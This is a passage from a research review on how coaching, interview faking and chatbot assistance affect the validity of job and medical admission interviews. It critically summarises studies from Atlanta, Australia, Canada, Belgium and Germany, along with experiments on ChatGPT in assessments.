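In 1981 the educational psychologist Samuel Messick described three ways coaching could affect validity. It can inflate a score without changing the person, which lowers validity. It can help someone who would otherwise score too low because the test is unfamiliar or frightening, which raises validity. Or it can improve the skill itself, so that the higher score is deserved and validity should not change. The Atlanta explanation is the second. Uncoached candidates misread questions or ramble, which adds a good deal of random error to their scores, and coaching removes some of it. If reliability rose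 from .60 to .80 and nothing else changed, a validity of .42 would rise to about .48.

The rise in reliability fits this account, and it is the opposite of what Salgado's model of homogenisation predicts.

But self-selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything in the session. Suppose an interview has a reliability of .75 and a validity of .30 among people who stay away, and the volunteers are a more mixed group, including both the ablest officers and some who are desperate for help. If real ability varies 30% more widely among the volunteers, and interviewers' errors are equally large in both groups, reliability among the volunteers will be .84 and validity about .40.

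The sample is also small for comparing validity between groups. If the 146 people split evenly and validity was .20 in the uncoached group, it would have to reach about .49 in the coached group for the difference to be statistically significant. Maurer and colleagues write only that validity "was observed to be higher". The finding is decent evidence that coaching doesn't have to destroy an interview's validity, but it only weakly supports the claim that coaching improves it.

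The study measured validity separately among coached and uncoached candidates, but a city that promotes from a single list ranks both groups together. Suppose validity is .35 among uncoached candidates and .45 among coached ones, half of the candidates attend coaching, and attending adds one standard deviation to a score regardless of merit. Validity on the combined list is then .36, because the attendees' unfair advantage cancels nearly all the gain in accuracy. If everyone attended, validity would be .45. On these assumptions, an employer that runs a good session has a strong reason to get every candidate to attend.

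Promotion also differs from hiring because these candidates had worked in the department for years. They had real knowledge to organise, and their superiors could check what they said. Levashina and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which fewer candidates used impression management in structured interviews for promotion, and suggest this was because their claims might be checked immediately. A 22-year-old applying to join the police has less experience to organise and could more easily invent some.

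### Coaching and repeat attempts in medical admissions

The medical evidence does concern outsiders. Many medical schools use the multiple mini-interview, a circuit of short stations that assessors score separately. In Australia, applicants at the time first sat a written test, the Undergraduate Medicine and Health Sciences Admission Test (UMAT), which covered logical reasoning, understanding people and non-verbal reasoning. Companies sold coaching for it, and one charged about $1,700 for a weekend workshop.

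Griffin, Harding and colleagues (2008), in *Does practice make perfect?*, surveyed 287 of the 340 applicants whom the University of Western Sydney had invited to interview. Of these, 51.4% had attended coaching. Their total interview scores did not differ from those of uncoached applicants, even after adjustment for school results, sex and age. Coached applicants did worse on the communication station, one of nine. But with nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference by luck, so this result deserves little weight.

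Griffin and colleagues offer several reasons why coaching may have failed. Interviewers may have marked down answers that sounded rehearsed. Questions about past behaviour may have left less room for stock answers, and a few minutes at each station may have been too short for charm to affect the scores. The survey asked about coaching for the written test. Most of those programmes also covered interviews, but some applicants may have had very little interview practice. A study of this size would also fairly often have missed a gain smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

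Seventeen of the applicants had failed to get in the year before and were sitting the interview a second time. As a group they rose from 0.72 standard deviations below the average to exactly average, and seven of them did well enough for a place. The university had kept two stations unchanged, written new versions of four and replaced three completely, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from:

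| Station in the second year | Average improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Same questions as before | 0.53 |
| New version of an earlier station | 0.57 |
| Completely new content | No improvement |

Familiar content seems to explain the improvement better than regression to the mean does, as far as 17 people can support a conclusion. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who failed were partly unlucky the first time. But bad luck in the first year would have lowered scores at every station, so the table should have shown a recovery at the new stations too. The improvement was as large on the reworked stations as on the identical ones, so these applicants had apparently learned how to handle a type of problem. Memorised answers would have helped them more where the questions were the same.

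A much larger Canadian group improved less. Raghavan and Martin (2014), in *Multiple mini interview performance of repeat applicants to medical school admission*, examined the records of 1,151 applicants to the University of Manitoba, 295 of whom were interviewed more than once. These repeat applicants averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale at their first interview and 4.38 over all attempts, which implies about 4.47 for the later ones, a gain of roughly a third of a standard deviation. They still scored below applicants interviewed only once, who averaged 4.66. Scores rose gradually from the second attempt to the fourth, and Raghavan and Martin think that growing older may have contributed as much as practice. Manitoba used 88 different questions over five years and reused fewer than half of them.

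An earlier Canadian study, which both papers cite, found that giving candidates the actual questions shortly beforehand did not raise their scores. This may be because candidates need practice under interview conditions more than time to work out good answers. The Australian applicants' views fit this explanation, since they rated a practice run at a station as more useful than either coaching or interviews at other universities.

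Western Sydney later changed how it shortlisted applicants, and the share of interviewees with commercial coaching fell to 35.5%. Griffin and Hu (2015), in *Reducing the impact of coaching on selection into medicine*, compared 122 coached interviewees with 222 uncoached ones and again found no reliable difference on either the written test or the interview. The coaching was again for the written test, the UMAT, so the result shows that taking a UMAT course did not reliably improve interview scores. The study did not test the effect of intensive interview practice, such as practising every evening for two weeks.

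The coached applicants in both comparisons had slightly better school marks than the uncoached ones. One would expect stronger students to interview at least as well, so the groups' equal interview scores are, if anything, slight evidence against the effectiveness of coaching. Griffin and Hu suspect that applicants who feel they need a course, despite marks that would probably get them shortlisted anyway, are less confident or more easily persuaded by advertising.

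### How coached students did later

Griffin, Yeomans and Wilson (2013), in *Students coached for an admission test perform less well*, followed the first two intakes of a new Australian medical school through the course. Students who had been coached for the UMAT admission test got lower grades overall than the others. In the first intake, they did worse in every year of the degree. The second intake showed a similar gap, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers controlled for admission test scores and earlier academic results, so they were roughly comparing coached and uncoached students with the same score.

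Griffin and Hu mention two possible explanations. One is that coaching inflated the scores and let weaker students in, and the other is that students who rely on coaching struggle where no coach is available. Evidence on the size of coaching gains counts against the first. Griffin, Carless and Wilson (2013), in *The effect of commercial coaching on selection test performance*, examined 402 final-year school students and found no benefit on two of the three parts of the test. On the third, non-verbal reasoning, students who were already strong academically did better with coaching, while weaker students did slightly worse.

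Assume that coaching raises scores on the whole test by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is generous, and that the test correlates .20 with grades. Coached students' grades would then be 0.05 standard deviations lower than those of uncoached students with the same score, a difference that no study of two intakes could detect. Any detectable gap must come mainly from the kind of student who buys coaching, or from habits that coaching encourages. Griffin, Yeomans and Wilson raise the second possibility and call for research on whether coached students develop a way of learning that holds them back.

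A record of which interview candidates used coaching might therefore help predict later performance, even where the coaching did not affect scores. Acting on that record would be risky, because coaching was a paid extra when these students applied, and the people who chose it may have little in common with people who use a free chatbot.

### Official and commercial coaching in Belgium

The best data on coaching and later performance come from a situational judgement test, a written test that describes situations from work and asks which response is best. The Belgian government used one with 30 questions about dealing with patients in its entrance examination for medical schools. Its questions resemble those in a situational interview, but candidates only have to recognise a good answer, not produce one.

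In *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* (2015), Stemig, Sackett and Lievens surveyed 1,085 people who took the examination for the first time in 2008. Free official preparation included a brochure from the test's developers, with about ten practice questions and the correct responses, and university information sessions with sample questions. Some candidates paid for websites or private tutors.

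| Preparation | Share who used it | Difference in test score (d) |
|---|---|---|
| University information session | 41% | 0.51 |
| Exercises in the official brochure | 69% | 0.39 |
| Paid websites | 18% | 0.16 |
| Informal help from friends or family | 40% | 0.12 |
| Free websites | 36% | 0.07 |
| Books | 20% | −0.01 |
| Paid tutor | 8% | −0.19 |

The two official kinds of coaching were associated with by far the largest differences. Candidates with better school records and better-educated parents were more likely to attend the sessions, even though these were free, but controlling for this only lowered the figure for the sessions from 0.51 to 0.46 and the figure for the brochure from 0.39 to 0.37. The negative figure for tutors is based on 78 people and could easily be due to chance. Stemig and colleagues think the official methods worked because candidates saw questions like the real ones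 and learned what made an answer good. They add that tutoring is unregulated and that some tutors may not know what they are doing.

However, commercial coaching can work. In *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*, Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) estimated its effect at about half a standard deviation in the same Belgian examination, among people who had failed once, paid for coaching and tried again. Stemig and colleagues suggest that failure may have made these candidates more attentive, but they leave the disagreement unresolved. Coaching effects also vary from test to test. In a 2006 experiment that Stemig and colleagues describe, students coached by researchers in the commercial style scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than uncoached students on one situational judgement test and 0.22 lower on another.

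Stemig and colleagues then checked whether the test still predicted grades in interpersonal skills courses. They had grades for 154 students, because most candidates fail the examination and some medical schools had no such course. The correlation between test scores and grades was .169. Holding all seven kinds of preparation constant lowered it to .153, and holding only the two official kinds constant lowered it to .160.

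Holding preparation constant made the test predict slightly worse, because students who had prepared officially also tended to get somewhat better grades. If preparation had only inflated some people's scores, holding it constant would have removed the inflation and made the test predict better. The correlation between attending a session and later grades was .13. By the formula for unequal gains, a correlation of about .02 would have been enough to keep validity unchanged in this case, provided the gains were unrelated to the uncoached scores.

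Doing ten practice questions had probably not made the candidates better with patients. Once the researchers controlled for the other influences, only the brochure exercises had a statistically significant link with grades, which Stemig and colleagues attributed to conscientiousness. People who don't read the official brochure are likely to be careless about other things too. So preparation may have left validity intact partly because it showed which candidates were diligent. Marcus makes a similar argument about self-presentation, but about cleverness rather than diligence.

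Although the study had 1,085 participants, this analysis covered only 154 students, so the true correlation among those admitted could be anywhere from about .01 to .32. All of these students had passed the examination, so the analysis leaves out anyone who was rejected in favour of a coached rival. Stemig and colleagues conclude that coaching did not materially degrade the test's validity. That fairly describes their data, but the validity was already low, so coaching could not have reduced it much.

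### From an official session to a chatbot

The organisers of the Atlanta and Belgian coaching knew how the assessors would score, chose to teach honest techniques, and gave everyone who came the same material. Coaching from a chatbot is not tied to the employer's aims in this way.

Hansen and Hansen cite a 1999 review that divides interview guidebooks into two kinds. "Answer-driven" books list likely questions with suggested answers, and their readers tend to say what the interviewer wants to hear. "Preparation-driven" books take readers through an assessment of their own experience, which makes their answers more authentic. A chatbot can provide either kind of coaching. An applicant who asks it to question her about her old job until she remembers a suitable episode gets something close to the Atlanta session. If she asks for twenty model answers, she gets the kind of help an answer-driven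 book offers, tailored to her CV.

Thousands of people read the same suggested answers in the books of that time, so interviewers could learn to recognise them. A chatbot can fit an answer to the applicant's employers, dates and job titles, which makes a borrowed answer harder to spot. It also helps a candidate with little experience more than practising five sample questions in a room full of colleagues could have.

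She can also practise for far longer. An hour every evening for two weeks is seven times the length of the Atlanta session. The average interviewee spent less than an hour preparing, according to a 1995 textbook by Barone and Switzer that Hansen and Hansen quote. The benefit of the extra hours probably depends on how well the chatbot guesses the questions, judging by the Australian repeaters, who improved on familiar types of station but not on new ones. Guessing is easiest when the employer publishes its competencies and keeps its questions for years. Levashina and colleagues point out that highly structured interviews are especially exposed to leaks, because they rely on a small, fixed set of questions that past candidates can post online. Griffin and colleagues advised medical schools in 2008 to rotate their stations each year, which matters more now that candidates can practise with chatbots.

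A chatbot without inside knowledge of the test may be no better than a poor tutor. The Belgian candidates gained most from people who had the real format and the correct responses. An applicant who pastes an official guide and its sample questions into a chatbot gets some of that benefit. One who asks for general interview tips may get the same advice as in books about the test, and the Belgian candidates who read such books scored no higher than those who didn't.

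The Atlanta result therefore applies best to candidates who have done similar work, use the chatbot to organize their own experience, and have accurate information about the interview. Internal promotion boards in police and fire services will see many such candidates. The result applies poorly to school-leavers and career changers with scripted answers, and no field study of human coaching has measured the validity of interviews with them.

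## Experiments on faking before language models

Laboratory experiments more closely resemble the case of a candidate with a script, because researchers can ask people to answer honestly in one interview and try to impress in another. The participants had no chatbot and usually no coach, so the experiments mostly show how an interview changes when candidates try to look good without help.

### How common faking was

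On a broad definition, almost every candidate fakes. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, collected 125 kinds of faking from earlier research, interview advice books and conversations with 35 job candidates, and reduced them to a questionnaire of 54. Candidates rate how far they used each one, from 1 (to no extent) to 5 (to a very great extent). Three groups of American undergraduates filled it in:

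| Type of faking | All their job interviews so far (589 students) | One real interview (85 students) | One mock interview (151 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Inventing skills, results or events | 88% | 75% | 58% |
| Building stories from real and fictional experience | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Borrowing other people's experiences | 43% | 34% | 28% |

Levashina and Campion's list includes making up accomplishments, but also laughing at the interviewer's jokes when they aren't funny and steering the conversation away from skills one lacks. The length of the list also raises the share of candidates who admit to at least one behaviour. If each of the 54 behaviours had a 5% chance of occurring, independently of the others, 94% of candidates would admit to at least one. In practice, the behaviours tend to occur together, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

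Typical candidates distort some details, but few invent a whole career. Even "inventing" includes white lies and promises to work weekends from people who probably couldn't. The average ratings for the three kinds of fabrication in the table were between 1.4 and 1.7, which is between "to no extent" and "to a little extent". In another group of 260 students, the statement "I used made-up stories for most questions" averaged 1.35.

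Press coverage tends to drop these distinctions. University of Guelph's *U of G Research Shows Most People Lie in Job Interviews* (2015) reported that 94% of more than 100 people admitted lying in a videotaped mock interview, but "lying" was the press release's word for what the researchers call deceptive impression management. A 2006 study by Weiss and Feldman did count lies, and 81% of interviewees admitted to at least one, with an average of 2.19. Buehl and colleagues describe the setting as the applicants' last interview, whereas *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a paper on ways to discourage faking, describes a single 15-minute interview, which would mean about one lie every seven minutes.

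Most of these people were students, who have little work experience to draw on and may fake differently from other applicants. *Predictors of faking behavior on personality inventories* (2021), by contrast, found very little faking on average among 128 firefighter applicants. It compared their answers to a personality questionnaire during selection with their answers three months later, when much less depended on the results. The study used a questionnaire rather than an interview, but these were real applicants for a dangerous job, and their honesty is a reason not to apply the 90% figures to every occupation.

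How interviewers ask questions also affects faking. Levashina and Campion gave the 151 students in mock interviews either past-behaviour or situational questions, with or without follow-ups. Students reported more faking with situational questions (an average of 1.83) than with past-behaviour questions (1.62). The difference was mostly in exaggeration and flattery. Fabrication hardly changed, perhaps because an answer about a hypothetical situation contains few facts to fabricate.

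Follow-up questions made a bigger difference, and in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. Faking averaged 1.91 with follow-ups and 1.52 without, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Students explained afterwards that they had taken the follow-ups as hints about what the interviewer wanted to hear. The prompts were standard phrases such as "Could you please elaborate?", which someone with an invented story can answer by inventing more of it. (Whether more searching questions would discourage faking is a separate matter.)

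Fabrication may also help candidates succeed. The 85 students who had just had a real interview filled in the questionnaire within 24 hours and reported the outcome at the end of the semester. Those who fabricated more were somewhat more likely to get a second interview or an offer, with a correlation of .25. The correlation for total faking was only .12, which could easily be chance. Levashina and Campion estimated that a student's chance of success rose from 31% with no fabrication to 77% with a little. With so few students, the 77% figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. It also assumes that a candidate can fabricate more without doing more of the other types of faking, but in practice the types were closely correlated. The University of Calgary's *Fake it until you make it not a good plan* (2018) draws the opposite conclusion from a later study co-authored by the psychologist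 Joshua Bourdage, and advises candidates to be honest.

### Two experiments on whether faking raises scores

Surveys like these cannot show whether faking causes higher scores, since bolder or better-qualified candidates may fake more and also interview better. Before 2019, two published experiments had compared interviews in which candidates were instructed to answer honestly with interviews in which they were instructed to fake, and their results conflicted.

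Allen, Facteau and Facteau (2004), in *Structured Interviewing for OCB*, tested an interview designed to measure organisational citizenship behaviour, a term that covers much of what this field calls contextual performance. They asked one group to answer honestly and another to act as if they really wanted and needed the job, and they told a third group which qualities the interview measured. Participants who tried to fake could not raise their scores.

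In *Assessing Personality With a Structured Employment Interview*, Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth (2005) found that students told to respond like job applicants scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those told to be honest, so the typical "applicant" outscored about 71% of the honest group. The interview measured agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The students were about to look for jobs, and experienced interviewers saw them in the university's career centre. The top scorers in the applicant group received $50. The students dressed for the occasion and seemed nervous.

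The second experiment looks more like a job interview. Nobody gained in the first, possibly because the incentives were weaker. Allen and colleagues only asked participants to imagine an attractive job. But Buehl and colleagues think even 0.54 may be too low. The honest students faced the same professional interviewers in the same career centre, and some of them probably tried to make a good impression anyway. In a 1989 experiment that Buehl and colleagues cite, people exaggerated their grades less to a computer than to a person sitting opposite them.

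Van Iddekinge and colleagues also gave the students a personality questionnaire, and faking inflated those answers more than the interviewers' ratings, which is some reassurance for employers that prefer interviews. However, the applicant instructions also disrupted the correlations among interview ratings that should have distinguished the three traits. Faking can therefore make it less clear what an interview measures, even when it raises scores only modestly.

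### The same students interviewed twice

Buehl and colleagues compared how well honest and faked interviews predict performance, which neither of those experiments did. In their study, 111 psychology students at a German university each sat the same 20-question structured interview twice, at least ten days apart. At least half the questions asked what students would do in future, and others asked about past behaviour. The order of the honest and faked interviews varied between students, so practice alone could not explain the difference between them.

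For the honest interview, a master's student met each participant in a departmental kitchen with comfortable chairs, used first names and asked for truthful answers to help test the interview. For the applicant interview, participants dressed formally and met a faculty member in a conference room. The researchers asked them to imagine applying for an attractive master's programme and offered 50 euros to the top 5%, but did not tell anyone to lie. The scenario was realistic because German master's programmes in psychology receive about ten applications for every place and many use interviews.

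Average scores rose from 3.20 to 3.62 on the five-point scale, while the standard deviation fell from .32 to .24. The preprint gives the effect size as 1.49 in one place and 1.26 in another. The first figure is the average gain divided by the typical spread of scores, so it is comparable with Van Iddekinge and colleagues' 0.54. The second is roughly the average gain divided by the spread of the students' individual gains. Both are more than twice the effect size in the earlier experiment.

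The researchers then compared both sets of scores with the students' grades, with peer ratings of their academic work, and with a questionnaire about university citizenship, such as encouraging other students who felt low.

| Measure | Correlation with honest interview | Correlation with applicant interview | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | .15 | .34 | about 8% |
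| Peer ratings of academic work | .01 | .24 | about 6% |
| Citizenship behaviour | .51 | .13 | below 0.1% |

If you picked two students at random, the one with the higher score in the honest interview would also report being the better citizen about 67% of the time. With the applicant interview, this falls to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For grades, the figure rises from 55% with the honest interview to 61% with the applicant interview.

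The fall for citizenship is far more certain than the rise for academic performance. Buehl and colleagues report both rises as statistically significant, but only because they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, whereas the probabilities in the table count both directions. The correlation of .01 with peer ratings also looks suspiciously low, because the same interview had correlated .29 with them in a pilot study of 66 students. The safest reading is that trying to impress did not harm the prediction of academic performance and may have improved it.

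### What the experiment means for Salgado and Marcus

As Salgado's model predicts, scores in the experiment rose, their spread narrowed and raters agreed less. Before the two raters discussed their marks, their agreement was .90 for the honest interviews and .78 for the applicant ones. This drop in agreement explains very little of the fall in validity for citizenship. By itself, it would have lowered the correlation from .51 to about .47, but the correlation fell to .13.

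The bigger change was in how the students ranked. Their honest and applicant scores correlated only .32, so many who did well in the honest interview were unremarkable as applicants. A student who scored 2.88 when honest, one standard deviation below average, could expect about 3.54 as an applicant, while one who scored 3.52 could expect about 3.70. Some of this narrowing of the gap is probably regression to the mean, but nobody can say how much because no group sat two honest interviews.

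The levelling seems to have hidden personality differences in particular. The measured personality traits explained 20% of the variance in honest scores but only 5% in applicant scores. Students' self-rated conscientiousness correlated .29 with their scores in the honest interview and .02 with their scores in the applicant interview. This fits the argument that a job interview is a strong situation, in which everybody knows how to behave.

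The results also supported Marcus's prediction that gains from self-presentation can be informative. The part of the applicant score that the honest score could not predict correlated .31 with grades and .25 with peer ratings, but −.03 with citizenship. The gain in the earlier formula was therefore informative about academic ability but not about helpfulness.

But the experiment gives much weaker support to his explanation. Gains correlated .18 with cognitive ability and .16 with the ability to identify criteria, and both results were again significant only in a one-tailed test. In this group, cognitive ability hardly correlated with grades (.04), and the ability to identify criteria correlated with them only slightly (.15). Multiplying each ability's correlation with gains by its correlation with grades gives about .01 and .02, so the two abilities can explain only about a tenth of the correlation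 of .31 between gains and grades.

Something else must explain the rest, possibly social or communication skills, which Buehl and colleagues did not measure. Students who work hard for grades may also work harder in an interview when asked to. The gain could even come partly from honesty, if good students had real achievements that they were too modest to mention in the honest interview. Participants averaged 2.23 out of 5 on a faking questionnaire after the applicant interview, up from 1.32 after the honest one, so most were far from making everything up.

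Buehl and colleagues suspect that faking may do more harm once it becomes clearly deceptive, though their own data showed no such turning point. They point to a 2005 experiment by Peeters and Lievens, in which a situational judgement test no longer predicted academic performance when students were explicitly told to fake their answers. Faking also seems to do more damage on personality questionnaires than in interviews. In *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude that meta-analytic evidence supports a decline in the validity of such questionnaires. Buehl and colleagues' explanation is that choosing a better option on a questionnaire takes less skill than improvising a better answer in an interview. If so, interviews may become more like questionnaires in this respect when a chatbot supplies the answers.

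### How far to trust the result

The most serious weakness is that the students rated their own citizenship. Students who think of themselves as helpful will say so both in an honest interview and on a questionnaire, whether or not others see them that way. The correlation of .51 may therefore partly measure how consistently people describe themselves. When students play the ideal applicant, their answers no longer reflect how they usually see themselves, and the correlation would fall even if neither interview predicted how they treat others.

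The researchers could have checked this, because up to two fellow students rated each participant's academic work, but they did not ask those students about helpfulness. Buehl and colleagues defend self-ratings by citing meta-analyses in which people rated their own citizenship only moderately higher than others rated it, and both kinds of rating had similar correlations with other variables. That makes the finding more credible, but peers' ratings would have been much better evidence. Allen and colleagues found that scores on their interview predicted coworkers' ratings of citizenship, so a structured interview can capture conduct that other people see.

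The two conditions also had different interviewers. Video recordings showed that the faculty member strayed further from the scripted questions and nodded more, and both habits were associated with higher scores. After adjusting for them, the researchers still found a gap of 0.35 points, compared with 0.42 before. The correlations with citizenship barely changed, at .50 for the honest interview and .14 for the applicant interview. The adjustment cannot remove every difference between the conditions, because it covers only the two habits that observers coded, and the interviewer always changed along with the room and the instructions.

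The study was concurrent, meaning the students' grades already existed when the interviews took place. The participants all studied the same subject at one university, and 93 of the 111 were women. The exact correlations are unlikely to carry over to a police force or a hospital, though these limits give no reason to expect the opposite result there.

### Why interviewers rarely notice

Interviewers are bad at recognising faking, so they cannot solve much of the problem by marking it down. Buehl and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2014 in which interviewers could barely detect faking, and in the 2014 study neither hiring experience nor the number of interviews conducted improved detection. This is not very surprising, because interviewers get almost no feedback on lies. They never learn that a candidate they rejected on suspicion was honest, and they may not find out that someone they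 hired had lied.

*Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) was a field study of 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers. Some interviews were live video calls and others were asynchronous recordings. Software helped to assess the candidate in some interviews of each kind. The study compared the deception interviewees admitted with what interviewers had perceived. Interviewers had difficulty detecting deception in both formats, but they were better at spotting extensive faking, the kind nearest to lying, in recorded interviews, perhaps because they could watch an answer without having to keep a conversation going.

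Candidates also reported less faking of every kind in the recorded interviews than in the live ones. Part of the reason may be that several common tactics need an interviewer, such as laughing at the interviewer's jokes or changing an answer midway in response to a frown. Candidates reported less extensive faking when software helped with the assessment. These differences reflect what candidates chose to do by themselves, whereas a candidate who can get answers from a chatbot during a recorded interview can fake without needing an interviewer to respond to.

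Weak detection also makes it risky for interviewers to act on a hunch. In an invented example, 30 out of 100 candidates fabricate a story, and an interviewer suspects 60% of them but also 40% of the honest ones. She will suspect 18 fabricators and 28 honest candidates, so if she marks down everyone she suspects, most of the people she penalises will have told the truth.

### Skill and conduct

Candidates in real interviews decide for themselves whether to fake, but these experiments leave out that choice. Buehl and colleagues asked every student to fake, so the students' gains reflect how well they could fake, not how willing they were. Willingness matters a great deal in real interviews. Levashina and Campion gave 156 students several personality scales at the start of a semester and the faking questionnaire at the end. Faking in job interviews correlated −.39 with valuing honesty, .38 with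 Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), and almost not at all with grades (−.05).

Ability may make people less inclined to fake. Among the firefighter applicants, those with higher cognitive ability inflated their personality scores less. Buehl and colleagues describe a 2009 study of questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds, in which more able applicants were less likely to fake but more successful when they did. Experimenters who tell everyone to impress therefore get some capable people to fake who would not otherwise have done so, which may make faking look more closely tied to ability than it is in real hiring.

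These findings suggest that when candidates fake, interviewers will find it harder to predict their conduct than their skill. The skill needed to fake well may be useful in the job, but the candidates most willing to fake are less honest on average, and interviewers seldom notice the faking. For example, a police applicant may get a higher score for integrity by inventing a story about admitting a mistake, although the lie should lower her score.

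Very little data supports this inference directly, and for now it depends mainly on 111 psychology students' descriptions of how helpful they were. Only Buehl and colleagues compared the two kinds of performance under honest and applicant instructions, and they knew of no field study of interview faking and validity. They suggest giving the same interview to current employees and real applicants, and comparing how well it predicts performance in each group. Such a study could test the inference properly if it used colleagues' ratings and disciplinary records to measure conduct.

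## Experiments with language models in interviews and tests

The German students in Buehl and colleagues' experiment had to think up their own answers within seconds. A candidate with a chatbot can skip much of that work, and since 2023 companies and universities have run experiments to see what difference this makes. Many test live AI assistance, while others study candidates who may not use AI themselves but believe that software will score them. Far fewer test AI rehearsal, which employers are more likely to allow.

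### Chatbots that help during the assessment

The interview preparation website interviewing.io ran one of the earliest trials. It had candidates secretly use ChatGPT in coding interviews and told the interviewers that the research was about something else. According to *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams*, a news report on the trial, 73% of the candidates who got questions copied word for word from a public question bank passed, and no interviewer caught anyone.

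Testing companies also tried ChatGPT on assessments. In 2023 Arctic Shores found that ChatGPT changed its answers to a personality test after seeing the job description, and gave more extraverted answers for a business development role. The company warned that candidates might soon all get similarly high scores, the bunching that Salgado predicted. HireVue (2024) reported more reassuring results for its own job tests. ChatGPT scored badly, gave contradictory answers, and took over an hour on assessments meant to last 20 minutes. However, HireVue has an interest in finding that its own product is safe, and a result from mid-2024 is weak evidence about the models that candidates use now.

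*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT at faking a personality assessment, with and without coaching. The researchers, who had no test of their own to defend, used two measures to detect faking. These were an impression management scale, which picks up people who claim to be improbably virtuous, and an overclaiming questionnaire, in which people rate how well they know various things, some of which don't exist.

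Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than people did, so a candidate who handed it the questionnaire would not reliably have beaten one who faked alone. Coaching, which for ChatGPT can only mean extra instructions because it does not practise between runs, barely lowered the impression management scores of either. It did make ChatGPT overclaim less, and therefore harder to detect by that measure. The results are already dated, and a hundred runs of ChatGPT do not represent a hundred candidates, who would each supply their own CV and word their requests differently.

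The kind of AI help may matter in coding interviews. In *Coaching or Crutching?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 200 job seekers a coding task and one of two kinds of AI help. "Crutch AI" supplied information when asked, while "Coach AI" offered guidance and feedback without being asked. People who used Coach AI were more confident about their performance and wrote more readable code, but outside evaluators found no significant difference in how well the code worked.

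Liu and colleagues suggest that the coach created a "productivity illusion". That seems a little harsh, since readable code helps whoever takes over the program later. If the 200 people were split evenly, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in how well the code worked if it was smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had help while they worked, so the comparison does not show how they would have done alone or what a week of practice with the same coach would have achieved.

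Canagasuriam and Lukacik's experiment, *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?*, compared spoken answers that people gave in asynchronous video interviews with and without ChatGPT. This too is live assistance, so the experiment is not evidence about candidates who practise at home and then sit the interview alone.

Experiments like these are good at comparing average scores, but averages alone cannot show how live help affects validity. To learn that, researchers would also have to compare each person's assisted score with their unassisted score and their later job performance.

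### When candidates think software is judging them

AI can also change an interview when the candidate doesn't use it. Many companies now use software to grade recorded answers, and candidates have to guess its criteria. Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied the effects of this guessing in *From Opacity to Transparency*.

They first recruited 466 people online to record an interview for an imaginary management job. One question asked about a time when they had to explain something complex, and another asked what they would do if they made a mistake that nobody else noticed. The researchers told one group that a person would evaluate the video and another that AI would. They told a third group that AI would evaluate it, and also explained what the system looked for. This included facial expressions, the sentiment of what people said and specific keywords,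 according to the university's own account by Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had told fictional stories, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. Those who expected an unexplained AI judge scored about 0.45 points higher on this deception scale than those who expected a person. They also felt more stressed and did less to point out their real skills and experience. All three differences disappeared in the group that got the explanation. The deception was mild even in the group that embellished most, which averaged about 2 out of 7. When the researchers repeated the two AI conditions with a bonus of $12 instead of $4, the results were similar.

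The team then ran a more realistic version. They paid people $3 to write 200 words about green technology and invited them to apply for a second job, designing a flyer, which paid $50 for two hours' work. To apply, 398 people recorded an interview, knowing that 100 of them would get the job. Another 398 people, most of whom had interviewed job applicants before, each read one candidate's writing sample and then judged that candidate's interview. The table gives self-reported deception and rated performance in standard deviations from the average, and the raters' suspicion of deception as an average rating.

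| What candidates were told | Candidates | Self-reported deception | Deception suspected by raters | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person will judge | 94 | −0.15 | 2.92 | 0.17 |
| A person will judge, with explanation | 100 | −0.10 | 2.91 | 0.07 |
| AI will judge | 103 | 0.30 | 3.55 | −0.23 |
| AI will judge, with explanation | 101 | −0.06 | 3.05 | 0.01 |

Candidates who expected an AI judge, and weren't told how it worked, again admitted to more deception and received lower scores from human raters. The typical candidate who expected a person outscored about 66% of this group. Explaining how the AI worked reduced deception and probably improved the interviews too, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The explanation made no difference to candidates who expected a person, perhaps because most people already have some idea what a human interviewer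 wants.

The AI scorer did not penalise embellishment. In the first experiment, a commercial system gave an average of 61.4 out of 100 to the group that expected an unexplained AI judge, and 56.8 to each of the other two. The system analyses facial movements to produce an "affinity" score, which its provider describes as a measure of traits such as politeness, trustworthiness and compassion. It ignores what candidates say, so it could not have detected embellishment. Melancon's article concludes that AI rating systems can't tell when candidates stretch the truth, but the study does not show how well a language model that reads the transcript would do.

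The human raters had read a sample of the candidate's work, and the researchers had asked them to compare it with the interview. Ordinary interviewers get much less help, so the raters' success may not contradict the earlier finding that interviewers barely notice faking. It is also unclear whether the raters marked candidates down for deception. The candidates who expected AI were more stressed, and nerves alone could have made their interviews worse.

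The raters also checked each interview for 14 signs of a truthful account, such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. The totals correlated −.13 with the deception that candidates admitted to, which explains less than 2% of the variance and is too weak to justify an interviewer accusing anyone.

### Playing up analysis and playing down empathy

Candidates who believe that AI is judging them also describe themselves differently. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI assessor with people who expected a human one. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college, and those who expected AI said they would approach a task more analytically, by 0.44 standard deviations, and less intuitively, by almost as much.

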